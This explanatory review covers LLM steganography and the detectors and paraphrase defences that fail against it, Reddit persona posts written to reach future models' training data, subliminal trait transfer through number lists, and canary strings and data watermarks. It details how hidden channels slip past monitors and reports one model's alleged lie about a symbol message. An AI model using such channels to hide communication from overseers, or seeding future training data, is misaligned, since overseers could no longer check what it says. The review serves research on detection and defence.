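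Detectors do about as well as guessing against some newer methods. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) reports error rates close to 50% for three detectors. It used 1,000 texts with messages and 1,000 without, and kept a fifth of them for testing. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, also scored around 50%. Three people who judged 250 texts of each kind also struggled to tell them apart. These results fit the theory, but a detector's failure is weaker evidence than a proof. With 400 test texts, chance can move a result by two or three percentage points, enough to hide a small advantage over guessing.

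All these detectors were trained on examples of the scheme they were meant to detect. Accuracy falls when the test texts differ from the training texts, a problem Dimgba and Williams (2026) also raise in *STEGOGUARD-LM*. There is no standard accuracy figure for unknown schemes, partly because researchers use different benchmarks. Yan and colleagues list differing benchmarks and unrealistic security tests among the field's open problems.

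Short texts help the sender because they give a detector less evidence and contain fewer tokenization mismatches. A scheme with a divergence of 0.01 bit per word needs about 1,000 words to produce the 10 bits of evidence that the one-bit code produces in 20 words. A sender can therefore split a message among many short posts, although a detector that knows the posts belong together can combine their evidence.

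### STEGOGUARD-LM

Dimgba and Williams followed hidden messages from sender to receiver through a detector and a rewriting program. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, generated 160 responses on conversational and technical topics, each about 64 or 256 tokens long. The researchers then tried to hide a message in each response through three channels.

The rank channel generates a new response in which each token carries one bit. It resembles the one-bit code for "cold" and "wet" because each bit usually determines which of the model's two most likely tokens appears, with equal probability. Even when the model assigns 99% probability to one token, the second most likely token appears about half the time, a divergence of roughly 2.3 bits for that token. The output includes oddities such as "pro Crastination" and "schedulING".

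The synonym channel changes a few words in the existing response, such as "start" to "begin", and carries only one to four bits. The third channel adds eight bits in zero-width characters and serves as an easy comparison. In the researchers' example, a 67-token response carries 67 bits through the rank channel and two through synonyms. All three channels worked in 104 responses, which gave 416 texts including the unmodified versions. The receiver could read every message before any defence was applied.

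The detector combines 17 measurements. Ten describe how probable the text is according to two other language models, five compare those models' results, and two concern the text's meaning. A separate scanner looks for invisible characters. For the 416 texts, Dimgba and Williams tested the detector only on topics absent from its training data, but with the same channels as in training.

The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random message-bearing text higher than a random clean one, was 0.986 for the rank channel, 0.725 for synonyms and 1.0 for invisible characters. Guessing gives 0.5. The combined F1 score, which balances missed messages against false alarms, was 0.893. This is only slightly above the 0.857 that flagging every text would have scored, because three quarters of the texts contained messages.

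The defence removes invisible characters and has Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, paraphrase suspicious responses. The researchers compared paraphrasing every response with paraphrasing only those flagged by a detector, which they tested at two settings, a sensitive one and one with a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Outcome, out of 104 | Paraphrase everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
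| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The paraphraser destroyed almost every message hidden in synonym choices that it received, but with the cautious setting it received only one of the 104, so a better paraphraser would not have helped with the other 103.

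"Destroyed" means the receiver could not recover the complete message. Some rank messages still produced a few bits after paraphrasing, on average about 7% of the original length. Of the 946 bits returned, 469 were correct, about what guessing would give. Adding randomness to the paraphraser did not clearly help, and 10 of 312 synonym messages survived it.

### The cost to clean text and the problem of rare messages

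Dimgba and Williams measured the harm to clean text on a subset of 48 responses. Ten copies of the sensitive detector voted on each text, but nine of them had been trained on the clean version, so the results may not hold for new topics. As a result of the vote, 16 clean versions were rewritten. On a similarity score where 1 means no change, these averaged 0.960, and the lowest was 0.924. The average for all 48 was 0.987, which includes the 32 that were unchanged. The responses also became about 7% longer on average. The same model did the rewriting and measured the similarity, and no person checked whether the facts or instructions had changed, so the actual harm could be greater.

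False alarms matter even more outside a laboratory, where hidden messages are probably rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a message, and a detector finds half of these messages with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million texts, it finds 50 of the 100 messages and wrongly flags about 10,000 other texts, so only about one alarm in 200 is real.

In the 48-response subset, the researchers also let the sender react to the defence, with the same ten copies of the detector. In the last of four rounds, a sender who always used the same channel got 10 bits through, and one who switched channels after each failure got 19 through. All of these bits came from synonym messages. The improvement involved only six responses and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

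None of the channels preserves the model's distribution, so the detector's success against rank messages doesn't apply to the exact schemes, which do preserve it. Its AUROC against those schemes should be 0.5.

### Destroying a message without detecting it

Paraphrasing can destroy messages that no detector can find. In most exact schemes, the receiver needs the sender's precise tokens, so changing one early word can ruin the rest of the message. An operator who paraphrases every response doesn't need to know which ones contain messages, but also doesn't learn whether any did. Paraphrasing everything also changes all the clean text, which is a serious problem for program code, quotations and legal wording.

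Senders can protect their messages by repeating information or adding error correction, but this takes up space. According to Jiang, Alkaid, a 2026 method designed to survive edits, carries about 0.2 bits per token. Jiang's own method carries more than three bits per token with a full vocabulary but doesn't tolerate edits. Dimgba and Williams cite earlier studies with mixed results. Roger and Greenblatt found in 2023 that paraphrasing greatly restricted hidden communication in their tests, while Mathew and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can learn to communicate secretly despite it.

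### Telling ciphertext from noise

Exact schemes depend on encrypted messages looking like random bits. This resemblance also makes a random-looking string on a web page hard to interpret. A row of 64 hexadecimal digits could be 32 bytes of encrypted text, a checksum for verifying a download, or a randomly generated identifier. In all three cases, each of the 16 digits appears about equally often.

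Statistics can rule out some explanations for an unreadable string. English text written as hexadecimal digits has obvious patterns because the space and a few letters are very common. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another symbol, which then appears as often as the original letter did. But a long string with no such patterns could equally be well-encrypted text or random noise, and a short string may not show patterns even if it contains a message in one of these simpler forms.

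Compressed data looks similar to encrypted data because compression removes repetition. It is often easier to identify, since most compressed files begin with a standard label and anyone with the right program can open them without a key. A piece from the middle of such a file has no label and may be impossible to decompress by itself.

A plausible decoding doesn't prove that a string contains a message if the person decoding it was free to choose the key. Take the byte 10110100 and a cipher that flips each bit wherever the key has a 1. The key 11011010 turns the byte into 01101110, the letter "n", and the key 11001101 turns it into 01111001, the letter "y". Someone who can choose a key as long as the string can obtain any text of that length. Attempts to decode symbol posts written by AI models have the same problem. A short key fixed in advance that produces a long readable text is much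 better evidence. Without such a key, the surrounding text is usually more informative than the string itself. For example, a download link next to the string suggests that it is a checksum.

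## Symbol posts and number lists written by AI models

AI models write unreadable text too. In 2025, chatbot users filled parts of Reddit with rows of emoji and alchemical symbols, which they presented as messages from one AI system to another. That year, researchers also found that when one model writes lists of three-digit numbers and another is trained on them, the second can pick up the first's preference for owls, even though the lists contain no message.

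### Manifestos, symbols and base64 on Reddit

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. The chatbot had taken on a persona, a character with its own name and interests, and the owner posted what it wrote. Most of the personas first appeared in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April.

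The posts included long manifestos about consciousness, recursion and a half-religious idea called the Spiral. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models. Other posts contained "seeds", prompts for bringing out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restore it later. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the intended kind of persona, so some of this text does affect a model that reads it as input.

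The symbol posts mix emoji with signs from Unicode's alchemical block, which begins at U+1F700. The sign for fire, U+1F702, stands for an AI system's self-awareness. Every character in such a post is valid and visible. Lopez says in a comment that the texts aimed at training data are usually in plain language. The symbols mostly serve other purposes, such as carrying messages between chatbots or acting as a kind of signature for one persona.

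In one exchange, two chatbots switched to base64, a standard way of writing bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. Lopez infers from encoding errors and worse spelling than before that the models did the encoding themselves instead of running a program. Base64 has no key, so Lopez could decode the messages, which included statements in favour of preserving life and avoiding violence. Base64 hides text far less effectively than the methods that preserve a model's word probabilities.

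### One symbol message in several translations

Lopez gave one symbol message to several models and told them only that its intended reader was an AI. The first attempts left out a few characters, so Lopez repeated some of those attempts and sometimes also asked for a more direct translation.

The models' replies shared broad themes. In Lopez's summary, the message begins with a statement that mind and heart should not be bound or thought confined. Five points follow, on language, reflection, working together, keeping records and healing, and then a warning about silence.

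| Symbols | ChatGPT 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| compass, helmet, memo ⇒ files, speech bubble | navigation, protection and recording lead to communication | good dialogue needs guidance, safety and clear records | before publishing, know your direction, protect yourself and take notes |
| falling graph ≠ hole | decline is different from the void | something remains after a decline | turn a decline around before it ends in a hole |
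| chain, cross, SOS → thread, needle, faint face | breaking chains of distress allows quiet repair | freedom to ask for help makes it possible to mend what is broken | when big systems fail, small repairs help people who would otherwise vanish |

The models differed more about the message as a whole. Gemini took it to be about the soul, while Kimi-K2 took it to be notes on protecting human imagination when machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly denied that the message meant anything, and Lopez considers at least one of these denials a lie. Lopez concludes that the message does communicate something, but that "the fidelity is rather poor". The emoji depict concepts, and the mathematical signs serve as a rough grammar.

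The models could agree this much without a private code because they have all learned what a compass and a helmet are for. A person looking at the same pictures might read them similarly. The test also didn't include the same symbols in random order, which might have produced equally thoughtful translations. Without a plain-language original, Lopez could compare the translations with each other but couldn't score them.

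### Doubts about the sample and about intention

Lopez gathered the cases by hand, partly in case an AI tool sabotaged the work. Lopez searched hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. The search found 115 cases, and Lopez guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

These cases show that the posts exist and share themes, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common the posts are. Lopez had searched only about half of the Reddit communities in a directory devoted to the subject, and people who never post about their chatbot don't appear in the sample. Lopez also recorded accounts because they fitted a pattern, which makes the cases look more alike than an unselected group would.

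It is even less clear whether the personas intend anything, since a model trained on many stories about machines with secret plans can write another one without having a plan. Lopez thinks the behaviour mostly emerged by accident and kept going because it leads people to spread it, but is increasingly inclined to say the personas are "trying" to reach future models. Commenters offered simpler explanations. One argued that people spread the texts because they believe their chatbot is conscious and in trouble, and want to help it. Another had seen language models write about recursion and "the void" in 2023 and 2024, well before these posts. A third traced some of the imagery to the SCP Foundation, a collection of horror fiction written by internet users.

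Nobody seems to have shown that the posts changed a later model. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, treats training data as one of several routes by which the ideas might spread, and notes that this could happen without any intention. It makes predictions but reports no experiment. According to a comment there, only about half of the cases Lopez originally tracked were still active in December. Another commenter thinks new cases largely stopped when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which would mean that the personas depended more on that model than on the texts it produced. But a fall in the number of posts is weak evidence about the effect of training data, because developers may have filtered out the posts or trained their models to avoid such personas.

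### A preference passed on through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, the common practice of training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the main experiment using the original code. The experiment has five steps.

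1. Give a model a system prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, and collect 30,000 replies.
3. Discard replies that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these replies, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
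5. Ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

Fine-tuning on any numbers can change a model's answers, so a control student gets the same training on numbers that a model generated without the prompt about animals.

Cloud and colleagues found a strong effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and a less consistent one in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They also passed harmful tendencies from one model to another, and used program code and written reasoning in place of numbers. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models, so the replications use open models.

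van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and then tried politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3 4B, and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none. Even in Qwen it sometimes ran backwards, since numbers from an elephant-loving teacher made the student less likely to name elephants. Chess moves also worked as training text, though less well than numbers.

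A classifier trained to separate a biased teacher model's number lists from control lists had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Cloud and colleagues had also asked language models to find the hidden trait by reading the lists, but the models failed.

The trait a student model picks up can even be a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. This strengthened an ability the student already had in part, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

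### Why a student moves in its teacher's direction

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher model and a student model that start from the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If the starting weights are w and the teacher acquires its preference through a small change t, the teacher's new weights are w + t.

Take an output that has nothing to do with animals, such as the score for 417 as the next number, and let g list how fast this score rises as each weight increases. When the changes are small, the teacher's score exceeds the student's by

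gap = g · t

where the dot again means the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. One training step of size η reduces the gap by changing the student's weights by

s = η (g · t) g

To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, multiply it by t:

s · t = η (g · t)²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was one small training step that raised its score for "owl", the student's step raises that score too, unless g · t is zero. Each additional number in the list adds another square.

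Suppose a model has two weights, and its owl score rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and 1 per unit of the second. The teacher's weights change by t = (0.2, 0.1), which raises its owl score by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the gradient of the number score is g = (1, 2), the gap in that score is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.04, 0.08). This raises the student's owl score by 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.08 = 0.16, even though it trained only on a number.

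The same change may not raise an unrelated model's owl score. If that score rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 3 for each unit of the second, the change of (0.04, 0.08) lowers it by 0.16.

The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the proof does not guarantee that later steps still point in the teacher's direction. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the algebra to many steps and find that a helpful term like the square remains, but other terms appear alongside it.

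In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned the digits, while the student was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged across 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

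The student's steps were only slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the alignment was positive 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The alignment that the theorem describes therefore causes the effect in this network, even over many steps.

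### Explanations from 2026

The theorem doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) show in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The student acquired the preference when they used the vector in place of the prompt, and its activations shifted in a similar direction. Preferences for animals whose vectors could not change a model's stated preference, such as giraffes and frogs in Qwen, also did not transfer through the numbers.

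Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the numbers are related in meaning to the animal, as nine might be to a cat's nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken any such relation, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that the signal depends largely on accidental quirks that teacher and student share. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text usually destroys the signal.

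The effect is fragile in other ways. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the researchers used that prompt again, and in 0.9% when they used Qwen's standard prompt. Without fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

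Other results conflict with the title's claim that the effect comes from LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect in the small open model Pythia-160M when they trained all its weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got preferences of almost 100% in the 8-billion-parameter version, using settings tuned for each model and three times as many examples. A failed replication may therefore mean only that the researchers used the wrong settings.

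### How closely related the student must be

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, using models whose starting weights and training text they could vary separately. They looked for students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than any control student's.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
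| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability that the student gives to the animal's name. Even the small gains are too frequent to be chance. In the group with different starting weights and order, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but the typical effect is many times weaker without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student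 also got worse at predicting ordinary text.

Preferences may pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Prose can contain hints that a filter misses and another model can understand, so this may not be the same effect as transfer through numbers.

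A symbol post works only if its reader can interpret it. Any capable model can make a rough attempt because it has learned what the pictures show, and a paraphrase in plain English would keep whatever meaning the post has. No reader has found anything to interpret in a number list, which works only through training and works best on a model closely related to the one that wrote it.

### Why the results don't extend to scattered web posts

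In the owl experiment, the student trains only on 10,000 examples from one teacher with one preference. Such lists would make up a tiny fraction of web text, mixed with human writing and the output of many other models. Lists from different teachers would shift the student in different directions, and much of the effect would probably cancel out.

A company that pretrains a new model from random weights also loses the close relationship between teacher and student that makes number lists effective. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its pretraining. Early copies acquired little from number lists, even from an effective teacher, and later copies were better at acquiring a preference. Lists that appear early in pretraining may therefore have almost no effect. The risk is greater in post-training, where a company may well train a model on the output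 of a closely related model.

This obstacle doesn't apply to the manifestos, because a model can learn ideas from readable text whoever wrote it, but no one has measured their effect. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor, but those documents all link the same trigger to the same response, whereas the Reddit posts vary widely and have no single trigger.

Researchers could settle the question by pretraining small models from scratch on identical web text, with a different addition for each model.

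| Added text | Comparison text |
| --- | --- |
| Symbol posts | The same symbols in random order |
| Manifestos about the Spiral | Reddit posts of the same length on other subjects |
| Number lists from an owl-loving relative | Number lists from the same relative without the preference |
| Number lists from an owl-loving stranger | Number lists from the same stranger without the preference |

The researchers would pretrain one model, then give it a preference for owls and collect the numbers it writes. They would pretrain a second model from the same initial random weights, with these numbers mixed into the web text. A third model, for comparison, would start from different random weights.

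Each addition should appear in several amounts, from a realistic trace up to perhaps 1% of the text, to show how much is needed for an effect, if there is one. Each model also needs several runs with different random starts, because chance can make a large difference; in the digit experiment, the students' accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. The researchers would ask every model neutral questions about animals and about itself, once after pretraining and again after post-training, because post-training might remove a preference learned in pretraining. They could also give the models trained on symbol posts a new symbol message with a known meaning, and check whether they translate it better than the models trained on shuffled symbols.

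## Strings planted to prove that a text was used for training

Some writers and researchers plant a meaningless string in a text before publishing it, so they can later test whether a company trained a model on that text. A random string makes good evidence because a model is very unlikely to predict it well without having been trained on it. A person who plants a string can also calculate the chance of a false result, whereas estimates based on OpenAI's vocabulary rely on assumptions about text that nobody outside the company has seen.

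Ordinary sentences are weaker evidence than planted strings. A model may predict one well because it resembles many others or because other pages quote it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who removes every extract of the Harry Potter novels from the training text. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" as the hero's name than to "Leo Osborne", a name about as common in Britain, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the books.

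The usual measure of how well a model predicts a string is its loss:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. A low loss means a good prediction. If each token is a random choice from 100 characters, a model's average loss over all such strings can't fall below the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The loss can be close to zero on a string that the model has memorised.

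### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known planted string is the canary in BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of test tasks for language models. The canary is a long random identifier written in hexadecimal digits. BIG-bench's creators wanted it to appear in the test files and in any discussion of them, so that developers could search for it and remove those documents from training data, because a model that has trained on the questions may score well from memory. Other test writers later attached the same string to their own work.

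If a model without web access writes out the canary, the string was almost certainly in its training text. It is less clear whether the test questions were there too, since the model could have learned the string from a blog post about canaries. There is evidence that GPT-4's training text contained both. OpenAI reported in 2023 that BIG-bench material had got into the training data (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, 2024), and it left the test out of GPT-4's published results (*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, 2026). *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) relays an experiment with 19 tasks, in which GPT-4 without post-training reproduced large parts of the code for several of them.

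*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists four later models that can reproduce the canary: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro does so reliably.

Google chooses to ignore the canary string. Dave Orr has confirmed that the company searches its training text for the test questions themselves. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers this the stronger method, because it also catches questions copied without the canary. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* objects that Google can search only for tests it has thought of, and recommends using both filters. This seems sensible, since searching for a fixed string is easy.

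It is harder to explain how the canary got into Anthropic's training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic says it drops documents containing the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. It also admits that unusual formatting let some test documents past its filters, which may be how the canary got in. One problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working led to 27903/32768, which would make the answer 60,671, but the model wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found rephrased AIME questions and solutions in the training data and asked test writers to attach canaries in future. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, refers readers to the same filtering steps.

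At least one large developer tries to honour canaries, with incomplete success, and another has decided not to use them. Models released since then may behave differently. Test writers can avoid depending on either policy by keeping their questions secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside organisations tested a Gemini model on confidential questions inside a cryptographically protected system, so that Google could not use the questions to prepare later models.

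### The rank test

A copyright owner usually can't count on the developer's help to prove that a text was used for training. The European Union, for example, lets owners opt out of commercial text mining, but they can't inspect the training data to see whether a developer has complied. Their evidence has to convince a judge, and they can get it only from the finished model.

Suppose the owner of an article generates 1,000 random strings before publishing it, inserts one chosen at random, and keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the owner measures its loss on all 1,000 strings. If the developer didn't train on the article, each string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. So if the published string has the lowest loss, the p-value for the hypothesis that the article wasn't used in training is 1/1,000.

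Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the owner draws N strings and accepts any rank from first to kth as proof, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. For any finished model, at most k strings can have the k best ranks (ties may leave fewer), and the owner's random choice had at most a k/N chance of being one of them. This is true of every model, so the owner doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained it. With 1,000 strings, accepting the ten best ranks gives at most a 1% chance of a false accusation.

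The unpublished strings are essential because a loss can only be interpreted by comparison. A loss of 3.9 could be unusually low or normal for the model, and the owner can't train a second copy of the model without the article to find out. Newer articles, which the developer can't have used, are a poor comparison because they mention events absent from the training data. The model may therefore predict them worse even if it never trained on the older article. Unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison, since the final version is usually better written and other websites may quote it.

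The guarantee also depends on the owner's honesty. An owner could test 1,000 strings on a finished model, find the one with the lowest loss, and claim to have published it. To prevent this, Li and colleagues have a trusted organisation issue the strings and record a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the owner's choice in advance. Even if every owner is honest, when 1,000 of them test a model that used none of their work, about one will get p = 1/1,000 by chance. A court would need to know how many tests had been run, or ask for more unpublished strings.

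### How many copies a model needs

Random strings are easy to recognise as evidence that a text was used for training, but hard for a model to remember. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tests two kinds of mark. One adds the same random characters to the end of every document in a collection. The other replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". It chooses at random which of 28 possible swaps to make, either once for the whole collection or separately for each word. Readers should not notice the swaps, but they change the tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer turns " have" into one token, but replacing two of its letters with lookalikes produces four.

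In small models trained from scratch, marking more than about 200 documents helped little. Longer strings continued to help, because averaging over more tokens makes the losses on the unpublished strings more alike, so an unusual loss is easier to spot. Choosing lookalike characters at random separately for each word made the lookalike mark about as strong as a string of 20 random characters.

For a much larger model, BLOOM-176B, Wei and colleagues used strings that were already on the web. Programmers' forums contain many hashes, which are codes computed from files that look like random hexadecimal digits. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on newly generated random ones. At a threshold that allows up to 5% false alarms, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training text. One 128-digit hash that occurred only 12 times had a loss about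 ten standard deviations below average. Repetitions within a single document seemed to help detection less.

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to catch copyists, and *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) tested the same idea with books. The researchers had Llama 2 write passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and put each passage into a different book up to 1,000 times. CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was then trained on three trillion tokens that included these books. Because some passages are harder to predict than others, the researchers divided CroissantLLM's loss on each passage by Llama 2's.

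The best overall result was an AUROC of 0.748, for 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions it fell to 0.639. Even at 0.748, the test ranks an unpublished passage as more familiar than a published one about a quarter of the time, so it is too unreliable for one owner with one trap. Stranger passages did better, at about 0.8. A trap of this size would also double the length of a typical book, since the books averaged 98,000 tokens. Meeus and colleagues suggest hiding traps in a web page's code, and they confirmed that a crawler collected one from there.

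Li and colleagues put invisible sequences into fine-tuning data. Their method has a practical advantage because the data's owner needs only the model's replies, not its probabilities. The owner checks whether the model completes the published mark, then repeats the check with 99 unpublished marks.

| Mark | Copies | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-bench canary | unknown | GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and others, sizes undisclosed | model writes out the string |
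| Random characters (Wei and colleagues) | 256 documents | 70 and 410 million parameters | detected, but more training text weakens the mark in the smaller model |
| Hashes already on the web (Wei and colleagues) | about 90 | 176 billion | reliable at up to 5% false alarms |
| Lookalike letters (Wei and colleagues) | 256 documents | small models | similar to 20 random characters |
| Copyright trap (Meeus and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1.3 billion | AUROC 0.748 |
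| Invisible characters (Li and colleagues) | 40 to 60 of 1,000 documents, fine-tuning only | 7 billion | 29 of 30 marks detected, no false alarms |

The difference between 90 copies and 1,000 is probably due largely to the models. BLOOM trained on about two tokens per parameter and CroissantLLM on about 2,300, so each repetition was a far smaller part of what CroissantLLM had to learn. The hashes were also spread over many documents, while each trap was in one book. Planted strings are even easier to detect after fine-tuning, because marked documents can make up several percent of the data.

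Marks from different owners can interfere with one another. In tests by Li and colleagues, 50 owners marked separate parts of the same fine-tuning data. The models still completed the invisible marks more than 80% of the time, but the lookalike marks became undetectable. A word has only a few lookalike spellings, so one owner's unpublished version is often another owner's published one, and comparing an owner's published and unpublished versions no longer shows whether a model was trained on that owner's text.

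### Unequal protection across languages

Lookalike and invisible characters can also mark a finished text so that its owner can recognise it, for example after someone copies it to another site. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works in 40 language varieties written in 24 scripts.

They first calculated each language's capacity, the average number of hidden bits per character. A character with k possible forms, including the original, can carry log₂ k bits. If half the characters in a text have eight forms and the rest have only one, the capacity is 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5 bits. Invisible characters between the letters raise the capacity by up to 2.3 bits.

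English has a capacity of 7.09 bits per character, compared with 2.14 for Khmer. The script accounts for 96% of the variation in capacity. Unicode contains many variants of Latin letters, including full-width and mathematical ones, but hardly any for most scripts of South and South-East Asia. Languages with fewer digital resources tend to use the scripts with fewer variants. These figures are generous because they include substitutes that a reader or a simple filter might notice. With only the substitutes that Unicode allows in identifiers, the capacity from lookalikes in English falls from 4.78 bits to 1.42.

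Nemecek and colleagues then measured how much text a detector needs to find 95% of marks with a 1% false alarm rate. With the marked text intact, it needed about 2 characters in Persian and 5 in Khmer. Some programs drop invisible characters when a user copies and pastes text. After such a copy, the detector still needed only about 2 characters in English or Persian, but it needed 93 in Lao. Lao has few lookalike characters, so most of its capacity to carry a mark had come from the invisible ones.

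NFKC normalisation, which replaces special variants of a character with the standard one, removed 96% of such variants. It kept 93% of lookalikes from other scripts, because a Cyrillic "а" is a separate letter from the Latin "a". On average, 83% of the capacity survived. Combining several Unicode clean-up steps erased the mark in every language.

These tests are much easier than proving that a model was trained on a text. The detector had the secret key, the original text and the marked copy, so it can find a mark in two characters even if that mark might have no measurable effect on a model. Without a key, odd characters are weak evidence of anything. In April 2025, people noticed unusual spaces in the output of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

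### Owners and developers want different things

The owner of a text wants the planted string to survive until training, but developers have good reasons to delete it. A passage repeated hundreds of times looks like spam, and invisible characters may carry hidden instructions. Removing repeated text, known as deduplication, also saves computing power and often improves the model.

Meeus and colleagues expect most traps to survive deduplication because developers usually compare whole documents, and searching for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. But Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, note that the builders of some large datasets remove exact repetitions of 50 tokens or more, which would catch a 100-token trap. Shilov and colleagues tried making each copy slightly different. In a fine-tuning test with ten copies, changing four tokens in each lowered the AUROC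 only from 0.90 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. When the changes were evenly spaced, no two copies shared a run of 50 tokens, so this kind of deduplication would miss them.

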